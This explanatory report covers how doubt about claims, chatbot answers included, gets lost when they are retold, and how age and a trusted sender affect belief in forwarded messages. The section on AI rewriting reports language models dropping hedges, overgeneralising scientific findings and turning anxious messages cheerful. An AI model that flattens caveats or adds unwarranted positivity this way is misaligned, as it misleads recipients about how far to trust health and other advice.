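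So the harm is mainly that reliable claims lose their advantage over unreliable ones. If the father hears from one child what the pharmacist said, and from another what a chatbot guessed, the pharmacist's advice has lost most of its advantage by the time it reaches him. We can't expect him to make up for this by being warier of hearsay. When the researchers told listeners that a message was second-hand, the listeners did not rate it as less reliable on average. Hesitations and self-corrections in a retelling did not make them doubt the original either.

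Stating doubt as a number did little to preserve it in retelling. In another version of the experiment, with 181 people retelling and 834 listening, the forecasters predicted a change of 8% or 10% and said they were 90% or 10% confident. About 45% of retellings included the predicted figure and 25% the confidence figure. The loss of the claim fell to 13%, but the loss of information about its reliability stayed at 89%. If a chatbot told its user "I am only 10% sure", the user would often repeat the answer without the 10%.

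These were strangers talking about the economy, shortly after hearing the original, and they were not allowed to keep quiet. A daughter has more at stake when the subject is her father's heart. She may decide not to pass on an answer that she doubts, or she may make a point of telling him to check. On the other hand, the unreliable forecasts had doubt running all through them, and many chatbot answers have only a line of small print underneath. If people drop the first kind of warning nine times out of ten, there is little reason to expect better of the second. ("Nine times out of ten" is loose, since the 91% measures listeners' beliefs and not the number of messages.)

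Warnings also get lost outside experiments. Graeber and colleagues cite the "4% rule", standard advice on how much retirees can safely withdraw from their savings each year. It comes from a 1994 paper whose author warned that his data were unrepresentative and dangerous to extrapolate from. He later said he was surprised by how quickly people had dropped the caveats and made it a rule.

### Why people leave the doubt out

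People can leave out doubt even when they think it matters. When Graeber and colleagues asked participants how much each kind of information would improve their chance of a bonus, the average answers were 71% for the prediction and 68% for its reliability. People who had left reliability out gave similar answers. In a further experiment, the researchers told half of 501 participants that their pay depended equally on conveying both. Messages from that half still lost about 65% of the information about reliability, compared with 40% for the prediction.

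Doubt does not seem to be harder to put into words. When the researchers let 97 people choose which of the two they wanted to be paid for conveying, 62% chose reliability, and nearly everyone conveyed what they had chosen.

Minutes after recording their messages, participants could still describe how reliable the original forecasts had been about as well as people who had only just heard the forecasts. When asked directly, 64% said they had not passed on how reliable the forecasts were.

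The remaining problem is a narrower failure of memory. Psychologists distinguish cued recall, in which a prompt points to what you have to remember, from free recall, in which you have to think of it unprompted. The participants could recall the warning when asked, but it did not occur to them while they were busy talking.

To test this, the researchers added prompts to the task. Just before recording, each of 244 new participants had to confirm that both the prediction and its reliability counted towards the bonus. A reminder in large red letters stayed on the screen while they spoke. Nearly 80% of the retellings included something about reliability. The loss of reliability information fell to 39%, from 65% in the otherwise similar experiment without the prompts.

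The reminder reversed the gap between the two losses, because the loss of the claim rose from 40% to 53%. People who talked more about how far to trust the forecast conveyed less of the forecast itself. Losing part of a chatbot's answer this way is helpful if the answer is made up but harmful if it is correct, and the sender does not know which it is.

The reminder might work less well in a real app. The participants had also answered extra questions to check that they understood the task, and they had money at stake. Neither would be true of people who see a line of text under a share button. With the reminder, listeners judged the unreliable forecasts as the originals deserved, but they still underrated the reliable ones. Perhaps doubt is easy to pass on once somebody thinks of it, or perhaps the reminder made every retelling sound a bit less trustworthy.

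Doubt may be slow to come to mind partly because people rarely ask about it. Graeber and colleagues used a language model to find the questions in 1,251 recorded conversations from the British National Corpus, a collection of everyday English. It found 19,863 that asked for second-hand information, such as a weather forecast or a piece of news. Only two of them explicitly asked how certain the answer was or where it came from. The model will have misclassified some questions, but only a great many mistakes would change the result.

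Hints make people more likely to pass on how reliable a claim is. Participants who heard two forecasts full of words like "definitely" or "possibly" were 10 percentage points more likely to mention a forecast's reliability than those who heard only one such forecast, a relative increase of nearly half. Something similar seems to happen in conversation, where answers contain more signs of doubt or confidence when the question does.

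Expressions of doubt or confidence are also easy to forget because they resemble one another. People hear "maybe" and "I'm quite sure" in thousands of conversations, but may hear a particular painkiller named in only one. In the same corpus, statements about reliability were about 40% more similar in meaning to each other than statements of the claims themselves were. The more similar two memories are, the more easily one interferes with recall of the other. This may also explain why the warning "it can make mistakes" is so easy to forget, although the researchers did not test chatbot notices.

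### Forgetting the reason for doubt

Those participants spoke within minutes. Families often pass things on days or weeks later, when someone's knee starts to hurt or the subject comes up over lunch, and by then they may actually have forgotten the warning. People are poor at remembering where they learned something, and this tends to get worse with age.

In the classic demonstration, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave students articles on current controversies and attributed them to either a trusted or a distrusted source. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. At first, the trusted sources changed more minds. Four weeks later the difference had largely disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had faded while agreement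 with the distrusted ones had grown.

Psychologists call the second of these changes the sleeper effect. Someone reads a persuasive message along with a reason to discount it, and is not persuaded. Over time, the reader stops connecting the reason with the message, and the message becomes more persuasive than it was at first. The term is often used too loosely. A true sleeper effect requires belief to rise, so it does not include cases where a claim merely fades more slowly than its warning and leaves the reader no more convinced than before.

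A message that people have reason to doubt does not always become more persuasive over time. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, a meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), found that for this to happen, both the message and the reason for doubting it had to make a strong impression at the start. The effect was larger when people learned the reason after reading the message, and when they were able and motivated to think about what they read.

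The ordinary interface notice fails the first of these conditions. In Liao and Sundar's experiment with false health advice, the warning icon did not lower trust, so there was no doubt to wear off later. The askers and relatives most at risk are those for whom a warning worked. For example, the father might find the chatbot's answer convincing, then drop the idea when his other daughter tells him that it came from ChatGPT, which makes things up. He has then received a strong message followed by a strong reason to doubt it, on a subject he cares about. A month later he may remember having read somewhere that the two drugs are fine together.

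This extrapolates from the experiments in the meta-analysis, which predate chatbots by nearly two decades. They measured attitudes, whereas a question about medicines has a right answer that the father could check again. Repeating the correction might also help the doubt last. But the effect is still a reason not to rely on a single correction after the event, because it occurs under conditions close to those of a successful fact check, in which a convincing rebuttal follows a plausible claim.

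### When AI does the rewriting

People also ask chatbots to retell answers for them, such as by shortening an answer, translating it for a grandmother, or turning it into a friendlier message for the group. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied a simplified version of this, in which AI passes text only to AI. They gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They then gave the result to a fresh session of the same model with the same instruction, and continued for 100 steps. They ran 100 of these chains for each starting text.

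Family messages don't go through 100 rewrites, so the first few steps matter most here. One starting text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three public libraries. The researchers marked 26 details in it. On average, about nine were left by the end, and most of the losses came within the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, but half of the hedges were gone after one rewrite, and quotations and percentages tended to disappear within three.

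"The half-life of hedges" has the result closest to a family's situation, but its evidence is limited. The article it used had only two hedges, a budget that was "likely to increase" and a mayor who "acknowledged concerns". The instruction to share "the important parts" also encouraged the model to cut, and a request for a translation or a friendlier tone might preserve more hedges. The result shows that one request for a summary can remove a hedge, but not how often this happens in general.

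The researchers then asked about 200 people to read either the original article or the version from the end of the chains. On four factual questions, 81% of answers were correct among those who read the original, compared with 42% among those who read the rewritten version. Of the second group, 78% knew how much the city would spend and 88% knew how many residents supported the plan, but only 1% could identify the councilman who had voted against it and warned that it would go over budget. Readers noticed that something was missing and rated the shorter text as less informative, but support for the plan was about the same in both groups.

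Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested certainty directly by writing ten versions of a short text on artificial sweeteners and weight. All had the same facts, but their tone ranged from "tentative observation" to "mathematical fact". The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on an assertiveness scale of 0 to 10, and after 100 steps all ten scored about 4.4. Hedged texts gained up to 1.8 points, while overconfident texts lost up to 2.6.

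AI rewriting can therefore lower certainty as well as raise it. Fabrications are typically confident, so a rewrite could make them sound less certain. But it would tone down a confident true answer just as much, and it would make a false answer sound firmer if the first chatbot had properly hedged it. Human retelling had much the same result in the voice-message experiments, where reliable and unreliable forecasts ended up sounding alike. In both cases, the recipient can no longer judge from a message's tone how well founded it is. The researchers scored the AI rewrites for certainty only at every tenth step, so it is unclear how much of the change happens in the first rewrite or two.

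Readers rated both a hedged and an assertive text on sweeteners as more credible and more convincing after the 100 rewriting steps than before. Their willingness to share rose from 3.2 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale for the hedged text and from 3.1 to 3.7 for the assertive one. They were no more inclined to use sweeteners themselves, which is worrying for the people who would receive a text that the sender wouldn't act on. But the comparison makes the rewrites look better than they should. The researchers had written the originals to sound markedly unsure or markedly sure, and readers gave both low marks for having an appropriate level of confidence. Some of the improvement probably came from tidying up this odd prose, and ordinary chatbot answers need less tidying.

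One change did happen in a single step. At the end of each chain, the researchers told the model to share the text with a human reader. This barely affected the library article but greatly changed personal posts about changing jobs. Anxious posts had stayed recognisably anxious in 96% of the chains through 100 rewrites for other AI agents. After one rewrite for a human, only 27% were still anxious and 55% had become hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that training the model to be helpful led it to equate helpfulness with positivity. People seem to do the opposite. *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (Grigorian and Ngoh, 2022) describes news becoming more negative as one person after another retells it.

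Nobody in these chains asked about medicines, and a post about a new job is very different from a message to a parent. But people often express doubt to their families as worry. If the woman types "I'm nervous about this, please check with the pharmacist first" and asks a chatbot to make it sound nicer, the nervousness is the part the chatbot is most likely to remove.

All of these chains used one model and one instruction. Evidence on a single rewrite by many models comes from summaries of research. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It looked for conclusions broader than the originals, as when "the drug reduced pain in this trial" becomes "the drug reduces pain". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did this in 26% to 73% of cases. In a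 direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for human ones. Asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem.

Companies have since replaced all of those models. The replacements may be better at keeping qualifiers, though in that study the newer models tended to do worse than the older ones. Readers will not notice that a qualifier is gone, because a sentence without "in this trial" still reads as complete and sounds no more boastful than before. Yet whether the father can take a painkiller may depend on such limits, including which patients a finding applies to, at what dose and for how long.

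A personal agent, an AI program that can act through a user's own accounts, can pass on an answer that the user may never read. A daughter can tell one to find out whether the two drugs are compatible and let her father know. The agent looks up the answer, then writes the message and sends it under her name. Any interface notice appears beside the answer in an app that she may not open. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains are the nearest thing to a test of this, and they suggest that the agent's message would be short, moderately confident and rather cheerful. They do not show how often an agent would add that it, and not the daughter, had found the answer.

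## Age and the sharing of false information

Older people, like the father in the painkiller example, have a reputation for believing and sharing whatever they see on Facebook. Records of what people post online partly support this, but when researchers ask people to sort true headlines from false ones, older people do as well as younger people, or better. Almost all of this research concerns news, mostly American political news, and none of the studies below tested how people of different ages judge a chatbot's answer.

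### Who shares false news

The best-known figure comes from the 2016 American presidential election. In *Less than you think*, Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) asked people in a national survey for temporary access to their Facebook profiles, then compared the links that 1,191 of them had posted with a list of fake news websites. Only 101 people (8.5%) had shared a link to any of these sites, 63 of them just once. But the over-65s averaged 0.75 such links each, compared with 0.26 for the next-oldest group. After adjusting for ideology, education and other differences, the researchers estimated that over-65s shared nearly seven times as many as under-30s.

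That ratio is imprecise because the youngest group shared so few of these links. The paper's standard errors imply a range from about 1.5 times to 29 times. With a second list of sites, from a peer-reviewed study, the ratio is between three and four. The oldest group shared the most links from either list, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

The age gap in sharing false stories hardly changed when the researchers accounted for how many links each person posted, and age did not predict who shared ordinary hard news, so older people weren't simply posting more of everything. But the researchers could not see what appeared in anyone's News Feed. Older people may have been more willing to share false stories, or they may just have seen more of them.

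On Twitter, a tiny group did most of the sharing. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered American voters from August to November 2020. Just 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. These "supersharers" were 58 years old on average, 17 years older than the average person in the panel, and 59% of them were women. Most seem to have been real people who kept pressing the retweet button, since three-quarters of their posts were retweets and the researchers estimated that about 7% at most were bots. Earlier studies of American voters had found a similar concentration. (People sometimes misquote the 80% as the share posted by everyone over 50. It is the share posted by the supersharers, whatever their age.)

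This concentration partly explains the puzzle. An experiment with 1,000 people from that panel would include about three supersharers, too few to affect the average. Older people in general can therefore be good judges of headlines while a few of them post many false ones. But Ben Lyons, a communication researcher at the University of Utah, says in Harvard Gazette's *Why are older adults more likely to share misinformation online?* that the proportion of people who share any misinformation is also higher among older adults, though still small.

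### How well people of different ages judge headlines

To say that someone is "good at spotting fake news" can mean two different things. Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to call claims true, or to call them false, whatever they are. Suppose that three people each read ten true headlines and ten false ones:

| | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | Correct out of 20 | Discernment | Response bias |
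|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 4 | 14 | 1.1 | +0.3 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 14 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Cara | 8 | 2 | 16 | 1.7 | 0 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a standard method for separating the two things:

discernment = z(H) − z(F)

response bias = ½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true headlines that a person calls true, and F is the share of false headlines they call true. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84.

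Cara is better than Ann and Ben at telling true headlines from false ones. Ann and Ben are equally good at it, but Ann leans towards belief and Ben towards doubt. If a researcher had shown them only the false headlines, Ben would have got eight right and Ann six, so Ben would have looked like the better judge.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, applied a more elaborate version of this calculation to the raw data from 31 American experiments, with 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people. On average, people judged 68% of headlines correctly. Older people had better discernment (an effect of 0.38) and were more inclined to call a headline false (−0.19), so they resembled Cara with a little of Ben's suspicion. For comparison, the difference in discernment between Democrats and Republicans was 0.42, and education had no clear effect. Discernment was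 similar for headlines about politics, COVID-19 and general health.

"Older" covers a wide age range in this study. Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* lists three age groups: 18 to 31, 32 to 47, and 48 to 88. The main analysis did not depend on these groups, but many of the people whose answers produced the good result for older participants were middle-aged. Sultan and colleagues also warn that older people who join online studies are probably more comfortable using the internet than others their age.

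The puzzle might exist only because the sharing studies and the headline experiments involved different kinds of people. Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler (2024) checked this in *Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news* by studying both behaviours in the same people. They used three surveys from around the 2018 midterm elections, with 9,944 respondents selected to resemble the American population. About half also let the researchers track which websites they visited.

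Over-60s averaged about half a visit more to dubious news sites than under-30s did, although at least nine in ten respondents made no such visits. Yet over-60s rated false headlines 0.16 points less accurate than under-30s did on a four-point scale. They rated mainstream headlines lower by the same amount, so they were no better or worse than under-30s at telling the two apart.

On this evidence, older people are more doubtful but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. This result may differ from that of Sultan and colleagues partly because Lyons and colleagues adjusted for political knowledge and interest, which rise with age. If older people judge headlines well because they know more about politics, that adjustment removes some of their advantage. Neither study suggests that older people are worse at judging headlines.

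### Explanations for the gap

Political loyalty is the best-supported explanation for why older adults share more false information. Ramos and Van Boven (2026), in *The age of misinformation*, showed political headlines to 697 people in Brazil and 1,716 in the United States around the 2022 elections in both countries. Some headlines were false, such as one claiming the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump. The researchers asked how likely people were to share each headline and, in a follow-up, whether they thought it was true. Age did not reliably predict how well people told true headlines from false ones, but older participants favoured their own side more, both in what they would share and in what they judged accurate, even after adjusting for income and education. Van Boven says in CU Boulder's *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why* that older participants "had different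 standards of evaluating evidence", depending on which side it favoured.

Both studies were exploratory, and saying you would share something is different from sharing it. The Brazilian result is still useful because Brazil has about 30 parties, so America's two-party system can't explain the pattern.

Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler also found stronger party loyalty among older people, but their figures limit what it can explain. In the first round of their surveys, over-60s rated false headlines that did not favour their own party 0.22 points lower than under-30s did. They rated false headlines that did favour it 0.07 points lower in the first round and 0.07 points higher in the second. Older people therefore believed false headlines that favoured their party about as much as younger people did, but were more likely to reject the others.

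The result was different for "hyperpartisan" headlines, which are heavily slanted but that no fact-checker has ruled false. When such a headline favoured their party, over-60s rated it 0.24 points higher than under-30s in the first round and 0.33 points higher in the second. Many sites on lists of "fake news" sites publish this sort of material. Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler therefore argue that measurement explains part of the puzzle, because the experiments tested outright falsehoods while the sharing studies also counted slanted stories.

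The political slant of false stories also matters. Experimenters usually show equal numbers of headlines favouring each party, but most dubious content online leans right, according to the summary of Lyons's talk *Dubious News and the Aging American*. Older conservatives' extra doubt about left-wing falsehoods improves their scores in a balanced test but helps them less online, where they see few of those and many right-wing falsehoods, which they are inclined to believe. This fits the Facebook data, in which 18% of Republicans shared at least one fake news link, compared with 3.5% of Democrats. But Guess and colleagues still found an age gap after adjusting for ideology, so the right-leaning supply can't be the only cause.

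Lyons also argues that older adults have smaller and more like-minded social networks, in which friends reward them for sharing what those friends already think. This is plausible and would matter a good deal for family groups, but the evidence is weaker, and Lyons acknowledges in his 2024 paper that the data could not test the role of social ties.

Moore and Hancock (2022), in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults*, found that a course in digital skills made older people more resistant to fake news. Many people blame the age gap on a lack of these skills, but this result does not show that they are right, because younger people might gain just as much from such a course. In one of their surveys, Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler gave a random half of the respondents ten tips for spotting false news. The tips improved discernment overall, with no sign that they helped over-60s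 more than under-30s, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference either way.

A list of tips is also a weak test of the idea, and the surveys did not measure anyone's digital skills. Lyons told the Harvard Gazette that digital literacy does fall with age, while news literacy, or understanding how news is produced, rises. These changes may partly offset each other when people judge a headline. A person can know how a newspaper works and still not notice that a post is an advertisement.

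In *Aging in an Era of Fake News* (2020), a review of the research, Brashier and Schacter conclude that cognitive decline cannot fully explain why older adults engage with fake news. They accept that older adults tend to forget where they learned something, but find that decades of accumulated knowledge help them evaluate claims. They also point to social changes, including greater trust in others, more difficulty detecting lies, and less concern for accuracy in conversation.

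Poor memory for sources should make repeated false claims more convincing. A claim that people have met before feels easier to process, and they tend to take that ease as a sign of truth. If they have forgotten that they first saw the claim somewhere disreputable, they lose a reason to doubt it. Lyons (2023) tested this in *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation*, using the same three 2018 surveys. People rated some headlines, then rated them again along with new ones about two weeks later.

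Under-30s rated false headlines 2.04 on the four-point scale if they had not seen them before and 2.09 if they had. Among over-60s, the rating rose from 1.83 to 1.98. Repetition therefore had about three times the effect on the older group, but they still believed the repeated headlines slightly less than the younger group did. Lyons describes the effect as small, about a third as large as the effect of a headline favouring the reader's own party. He tested only one earlier exposure, whereas someone in several busy group chats may see the same claim many times.

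More than one of these explanations can be true. For political news, loyalty and the skewed supply of stories are the main causes, and memory contributes less. Whether digital skills contribute is still unsettled. Loyalty and the supply of stories should matter much less for a question about painkillers, so health information is a useful comparison.

### Visits to dubious health sites

Lyons, King and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited*, tracked the browsing of 1,059 American adults. Exposure to low-credibility health content was rare but rose with age, and not only because older people look up health questions more often. Older people watched less on YouTube overall, but a larger share of what they watched came from low-credibility sources.

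The University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults* reports that 13% of participants visited at least one low-credibility health site over four weeks, and that these visits made up 3% of all health browsing. The top tenth of participants accounted for more than three-quarters of the visits, but this is less important than the fact that 87% of participants made none. It also adds little to the 13% figure, since the top tenth would account for about 77% of the visits even if every visitor had gone equally often.

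Lyons says that the age effect is "way bigger for politics" and suggests this is because false health stories don't make people feel they're on a team. This supports the idea that partisanship drives much of the political gap. But an age gap in health browsing remains, and party loyalty does not obviously explain it. People who saw dubious health content often also read dubious political news or already believed false health claims. They mostly reached these sites directly or from similar ones, and the researchers saw little sign that they came through Google or Facebook.

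The father in the example received the false claim in a message about his own tablets. He had not gone looking for a miracle cure. Browsing records can show which people seek out bad health information, but they reveal little about how people judge it when a relative sends it. The study also did not measure what people passed on.

### What carries over to a forwarded AI answer

Party loyalty is the strongest explanation for why older people share false news, but it mostly doesn't apply to forwarded answers about medicines or filing deadlines, which usually favor no party. It does apply when an answer seems political, as Grok's ballot list did under its Instagram caption. A loyal supporter of either side might have been tempted to share that post.

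Older people's doubtfulness may carry over better, but it is less useful with chatbot answers than with the headlines in these experiments. About half of those headlines were false, whereas chatbots got roughly one in eight practical voting questions wrong in the tests described earlier. Suppose Ann and Ben receive 80 such answers, of which 70 are right and ten are wrong, and judge them as they judged the headlines. Ann accepts 56 right answers and four wrong ones. Ben accepts 42 right answers and two wrong ones. His caution leaves him with two fewer false beliefs than Ann, but also 14 fewer true ones. That may still be better if one of the two false answers concerned a dangerous combination of drugs, but it is worse for most everyday questions.

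A forwarded chatbot answer lacks several of the clues people usually use to judge whether information is true. Sultan and colleagues found that people judged headlines better when they could see which outlet had published them, an effect of 0.44, slightly larger than the effect of age. In Sharevski and Vander Loop's *Older Adults' Experiences with Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), a survey of 119 Americans aged 65 and over with 21 follow-up interviews, most participants said they judged posts by their source and by checking facts. An answer pasted into a message has no outlet, and the chatbot's name is a poor substitute for one.

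Much of the standard advice fails for the same reason. The ten Facebook tips in the 2018 survey told people to check the web address, photographs and dates, and to watch for misspellings and awkward layouts. A chatbot's answer is usually well spelled and neatly laid out whether it is true or false, and once someone has copied it, there may be no web address to check. Two of the tips, looking for evidence and seeing whether anyone else reports the same thing, still work.

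Older people's knowledge should help them spot some false answers more than others. A retired nurse may notice that a dose is wrong. Someone who has voted in the same county for 40 years may know that an election date can't be right. But experience helps little with a rule that changed last month or a drug that came out last year, and it can mislead a person who remembers the old rule.

Distrust of AI could also protect older people. In Michigan Medicine's *Misinformation, AI & health*, Indira Venkat of AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes a "significant trust gap, particularly with AI-generated content" among older adults who look for health information online. But this distrust protects them only if they know that what they are reading came from AI. If a daughter passes on a chatbot's advice by writing "you can take both", her father has no reason to think it came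 from AI.

The memory findings probably apply best to chatbot answers, since they do not depend on party politics or on recognising an outlet. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* describes an experiment in which younger and older adults remembered with similar accuracy overall in most situations, but older adults were less precise about which topics had included a corrected story. A father who later hears that the painkiller advice was wrong might remember the advice and the fuss about it, but be less sure which of his tablets the correction was about. This would add to the sleeper effect described earlier.

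Memory for sources also depends on how well the source fits the claim. *Reading the news on Twitter* cites earlier research in which older adults remembered who had said something as well as younger adults did when the statement matched a stereotype of the speaker, but less well when it didn't. Advice about drug interactions fits a pharmacist better than a daughter who works in an office. If the same pattern holds for family messages, which is a guess, the father may come to remember the chatbot's answer as something the pharmacist told him. He would then credit it to a more credible source when he passed it on.

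In many families, the person who asks the chatbot and decides whether to send the answer will be younger than the person who receives it. If Sultan and colleagues are right, the younger person is on average the weaker judge of what is true, at least for headlines.

### Differences among older people

These studies define "older" as above 48, 55, 60 or 65, and the people in that group have little in common except their age. *Aging in an “Infodemic”* (Pehlivanoglu, Lighthall and colleagues, 2022) compared college students with people aged 61 to 87. According to the University of Florida (2022), participants read 12 full-length news articles, which offer more clues than a headline. The two groups were about equally good at telling real articles from fake ones, but within the older group, the very old showed weaknesses. A study that treats everyone over 60 as one group could easily miss this,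 because people in their sixties and early seventies will usually outnumber those in their late eighties.

A 2020 survey, *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world*, found that in Ireland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, older people were less susceptible to false claims about the virus, but in Mexico they were more susceptible. Most of the other evidence in this section is American, so it is a weak basis for predicting what happens in family groups in Mexico.

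It is also unclear how much of any difference comes from age itself. People who are 75 now first used the internet as adults, while people who will be 75 in 2060 grew up with it. *Age Variation Among US Adults’ Social Media Experiences and Beliefs* reports that social media users aged 50 to 74 were more likely than younger users to agree strongly that they find health falsehoods hard to detect. The researchers could not tell whether this reflects ageing or growing up without social media. If it reflects growing up without social media, the difference should shrink as today's chatbot users grow old.

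These studies are most likely to miss the people who matter most for forwarded AI answers. Researchers recruited most of their older participants online, and about 90% of those in Sharevski and Vander Loop's survey had been to college. An 85-year-old who uses a phone only for calls and family messages is unlikely to join an online panel or use a chatbot, so any chatbot answers they get will probably come from someone else.

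## Why people believe what family and friends send them

When a daughter asks a chatbot whether her father can take two medicines together and then texts him "you can take both", he judges the claim by what he knows of her. She has never lied to him about anything important and she worries about his heart, so he assumes she checked. Even if he is right about her, the answer can still be wrong, because her honesty doesn't affect how well a chatbot handles drug interactions.

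So each time someone passes a claim on, its apparent source changes. If the father tells his brother, the brother hears it from a man who has taken these tablets for years, which makes it seem even more credible.

### Who shared it and who published it

The best-known experiment on this comes from the Media Insight Project, a joint venture of the American Press Institute and the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. For *Who Shared It?*, Sterrett, Malato and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,489 American adults in late 2016. Participants first rated how much they trusted eight public figures about health, including Oprah Winfrey, Gwyneth Paltrow and the US Surgeon General. Later they saw a mock Facebook post sharing an article about the risk of type 2 diabetes. For some participants the sharer was one of the figures they had rated trustworthy, and for others it was one they had rated untrustworthy.

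The researchers also varied the publisher. Half the participants saw the article attributed to the Associated Press, one of the world's largest news agencies, and half saw it attributed to DailyNewsReview.com, which the researchers had made up. The text was the same for everyone. Participants then rated how well five statements, such as "It got the facts right", described the article, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 5.

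| | Associated Press | DailyNewsReview.com |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted sharer | 3.48 | 3.38 |
| Distrusted sharer | 3.15 | 3.08 |

A trusted sharer raised scores by about 0.3 points, and a real news agency raised them by 0.1 at most. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.83, so the sharer's effect was a little under 0.4 standard deviations and the news agency's was at most about 0.1.

The paper expresses the same result as partial eta squared, the share of the otherwise unexplained variation in people's answers that one factor accounts for. In this analysis it works out as

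partial η² = F / (F + 1100)

F is the test statistic for the factor, and 1,100 is roughly the number of people in the analysis. The sharer's F of 44.59 gives 3.9%, and the publisher's F of 3.82 gives 0.3%. In points on the trust scale, the sharer's effect was about four times the publisher's. The percentages differ by a factor of about eleven because they are based on squared differences.

Who shares an article has a moderate effect on how much people trust it. AP-NORC (2017) said people had "much more trust" in an article from an unknown publisher and a trusted sharer than in the same article from a reputable publisher and a distrusted sharer, though the scores were 3.38 and 3.15. Quartz reported that half of participants said the story got the facts right when they trusted the sharer, compared with 35% when they did not.

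The comparison of sharers was also weaker than one with purely random assignment. Of the 673 people shown a trusted sharer, 32% were Black, compared with 16% of the 485 shown a distrusted one. One likely reason is that the researchers could not show a distrusted sharer to somebody who trusted everyone on the list. They adjusted for race and other characteristics, but a generally trusting temperament is harder to adjust for and could account for some of the gap in results between trusted and distrusted sharers.

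The finding that the publisher had little effect is more robust, because the study's design favoured the Associated Press. The researchers excluded 242 people who saw the agency's name but did not know or trust it, and made no similar exclusions among those who saw the invented site. This should have exaggerated the agency's advantage, but the difference was still tiny.

Everyone in the experiment saw who had shared the article, so we can't tell whether a trusted name raises belief or a distrusted name lowers it. The difference matters for families, because few people get medical advice from a relative they distrust. The sharers were also celebrities and officials. Sterrett and colleagues suppose that the effect would be stronger for someone the reader knows personally, and they cite earlier studies in which people trusted online information more when it came from a friend. That is plausible,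 but closeness can also reduce belief, because people know which of their relatives are often wrong. A father may also trust his daughter without thinking that she knows much about blood pressure.

People do not seem to notice how much the sharer influences them. In an earlier survey by the same project, described by the American Press Institute, 66% of Americans who got news from Facebook said that their trust in the original publisher had a lot of effect on whether they trusted a story, while 48% said the same of their trust in the person who shared it. In the experiment, the sharer mattered more than the publisher. Participants gave the Associated Press credit when researchers asked about it directly, even though its name had barely changed their ratings. So a father who says he only believes what comes from a proper medical source may be sincere and may still believe his daughter's text.

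Sterrett and colleagues found that people trusted an article more when someone they trusted had shared it, while Sultan and colleagues found that people judged headlines better when they could see who had published them. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Sultan and colleagues measured how well people told true headlines from false ones, whereas Sterrett and colleagues measured only how much people trusted a single, true article. The Sterrett result leaves open whether a trusted sharer makes people worse at telling true from false, but it does suggest that a false article would have gained as much trust.

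People also remember who shared an article better than who published it. According to CBS News, about half of the participants could later name the sharer, while about two in ten could name the publisher. The gap may be smaller when the sharer isn't a celebrity, since celebrities are more memorable than news agencies, although a close relative such as a daughter is more memorable than either.

### The effect of the platform

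Many people say they distrust what they read on social media, which might seem to protect them from forwarded claims. Agadjanian, Cruger and colleagues (2022), in *A Platform Penalty for News?*, tested this with 3,008 Americans recruited online in 2018. Participants saw previews of two real but obscure news stories, one about a wrestler running for mayor and the other about a man imprisoned for stealing fajitas. Some saw the previews as they would look on a news website, and others saw them as Facebook posts from the newspapers' own accounts, with no friend or celebrity involved.

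People found the stories only slightly less credible on Facebook. Surveys suggest a far larger gap. In one that the researchers cite, 37% of Americans had at least some trust in information from social media, compared with 72% for national news organisations. People answering such a survey probably picture different material in the two places, and most of the difference disappears when the story is the same in both.

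Other participants saw a dubious or a credible story higher up in the feed. On average, this did not change how credible they found the target story that followed. The researchers also ran an unplanned analysis that looked at the two target stories separately. After a dubious story, participants found the less plausible target story less credible and the more plausible one more credible. If this also happens in family groups, which is a guess, a plausible chatbot answer could seem more credible when it appears just below a relative's message about a miracle cure.

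### Whether it matters that AI wrote it

Surveys suggest that the father might have been more careful if his daughter had written "ChatGPT says you can take both". *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) cites a survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries, in which fewer than 40% said they trusted and accepted AI systems, rising to 44% for uses in healthcare. But people may not act the way they say they do in surveys, where they also said that who published something mattered more to them than who shared it.

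Shulman and colleagues describe an experimental study of an online marketplace. Readers mistrusted personal profiles that AI had written, or that they suspected AI had written, but only when those profiles appeared alongside ones written by humans.

A family chat is a mixed setting of this kind, with one AI answer among dozens of messages that people typed themselves, so an answer labelled as AI ought to stand out. But a profile is a person's account of themselves, and a reader who suspects that software wrote it may wonder what the owner is hiding. Someone reading a message about tablets wants a fact, and may think a chatbot more likely than his daughter to get it right, in which case "ChatGPT says" would make him trust the message more. Shulman and colleagues cite another study in which experts judged ChatGPT's health advice trustworthy, partly because it was easy to follow and referred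 patients to specialists, although some complained of missing information.

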